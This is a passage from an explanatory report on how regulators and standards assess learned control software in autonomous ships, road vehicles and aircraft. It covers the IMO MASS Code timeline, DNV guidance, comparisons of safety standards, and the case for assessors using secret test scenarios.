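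The Code is goal-based. Working drafts stated a goal for each function, such as navigation, followed by what the ship must be able to do to meet it. The designer chooses the means and has to show that they work. For a learned policy, that includes showing what counts as "ample time" and "safe distance", since the collision rules still apply and don't define either term numerically.

The drafts also provided for surveys and a MASS certificate from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, on top of the ship's ordinary certificates. They called for documented software development, testing and change control. They did not specify how many simulated encounters a learned policy must pass, or how an owner should compare a retrained policy with the previous version. The IMO's definition of an autonomous ship requires technology "designed and verified to control actions without human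 intervention", so the flag state's surveyors have to decide what "verified" means in each case.

The master always has overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore. A safety case for a crewless ship must therefore show that people in the remote operations centre can learn of a problem and act in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy alerts an officer there 420 seconds before the closest approach to another ship. The officer needs 180 seconds to understand the situation, and the laden ship needs 86 seconds to turn 20 degrees, so it finishes turning 154 seconds before the closest approach. If the officer is already dealing with another ship and starts 180 seconds later, the turn ends 26 seconds after the closest approach. So the safety case has to cover the number of ships per officer as well as the software on each ship.

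The IMO gives these dates for a mandatory version:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a working group on how to gather experience with the voluntary Code |
| 2028 | Develop the mandatory Code from the voluntary one and that experience |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

With so few autonomous ships in service, experience with them will be most useful if flag states share records of encounters and near misses as well as accident reports.

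Classification societies, which inspect and certify ships for owners and flag states, have their own guidance. In its 2018 guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV asks the designer to describe how the ship will operate, analyse the risks and define safe states for when normal operation fails. Since 2025, DNV has also offered class notations that distinguish which functions are automated and to what degree, from remote control to full autonomy. In its 2023 recommended practice on systems that use artificial intelligence, it asks for claims supported by evidence over the system's whole life. The American Bureau of Shipping has also published requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions. These documents give a surveyor more guidance than the Code, but they also leave the developer to argue how much evidence is enough.

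### What technical standards ask about learned components

Manufacturers often use published standards to structure their safety cases. Three of the four below concern road vehicles. The fourth, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing, concerns aircraft.

| Standard | What it asks about learned components | Formal proof required? | Evidence of fleet consistency required? |
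|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, safety of autonomous products | A safety case that addresses training data, robustness and changes to the network, with independent assessment and indicators to watch in service | No | No, but it asks for control of versions and monitoring of vehicles in service |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | A search for conditions that cause danger without any component breaking, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and tests against set targets | No | No, but it asks for monitoring in service |
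| ISO/PAS 8800, artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the learned component and its data, verification against them, and an argument that they are sufficient | No, though formal methods are an option | No, but it asks for measures during operation |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, machine learning in aviation | A trail from requirements to data to trained model, for models fixed before use, and evidence that they work on new data | No, though formal methods are an option | No, but the model on the aircraft's computer must behave like the trained one |

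The lack of a proof requirement is reasonable because nobody can yet prove much about a large perception network. A standard could still expect a proof where one is feasible. If a manufacturer's argument depends on a small network or a filter with final control over the brakes, and the manufacturer offers no proof for it, the assessor should ask why.

The absence of any requirement to show that vehicles behave alike is harder to defend. Type approval under the 1958 Agreement requires manufacturers to build each vehicle to match the approved type, but inspectors can confirm that the parts and software version match without learning whether vehicles with different generations of sensors give way at the same moment. A manufacturer already has the simulator and the recorded scenes, so using them to test each configuration would add little cost. The aviation requirement that the installed model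 match the trained one shows that a standard can require this kind of evidence.

### Depending on the assessor's skill and the maker's candour

Supporters of approval by argument point out that no fixed set of tests could cover a city's traffic, and that a developer can train a policy to pass any set it knows. A safety case also has to connect the tests to the claim. In the safe-distance example, the policy would have passed a fixed test of 3,000 scenes, but an assessor reading the argument can see that only 60 of them support the claim about rain at night. A safety case also works for designs that the rule-makers didn't foresee, and after an update an assessor can reopen one branch of the argument without repeating the rest.

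Critics argue that a document written to show that a vehicle is safe tends to leave out reasons to think otherwise. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that caused the fire. The people who should have checked the document didn't find the mistake either.

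Makers can also withhold what they know. In October 2023, an autonomous car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report. An assessor who relies on the maker's account of an incident has little protection against such omissions.

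A long supply chain makes the evidence harder to assemble. British officials have considered letting a supplier obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the car, which would spare each carmaker a repeat assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they list drawbacks including that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility might be unclear. Mutual recognition is another weakness, because a manufacturer may be able to apply to the authority with the least experience of learned systems and then sell in every country that recognises the approval. The European Commission's proposal to harmonise audits of safety management systems would reduce this risk.

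Both problems are good reasons to give assessors evidence that the maker did not choose. Returning to fixed tests alone would miss most of what matters about a learned policy. Assessors could inspect raw logs, plant faults to check the maker's search methods, and run the policy on scenarios that they keep secret. Suppose a maker claims a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and the true rate is 3 per cent. An assessor who runs 300 secret scenarios has a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and should expect about nine. If the true rate is 0.2 per cent, the chance of seeing a failure is 45 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if the maker's claim is correct, so the test could not reliably tell the two rates apart. Understatements this small will show up only in records from service, and only if the authority receives all of them.
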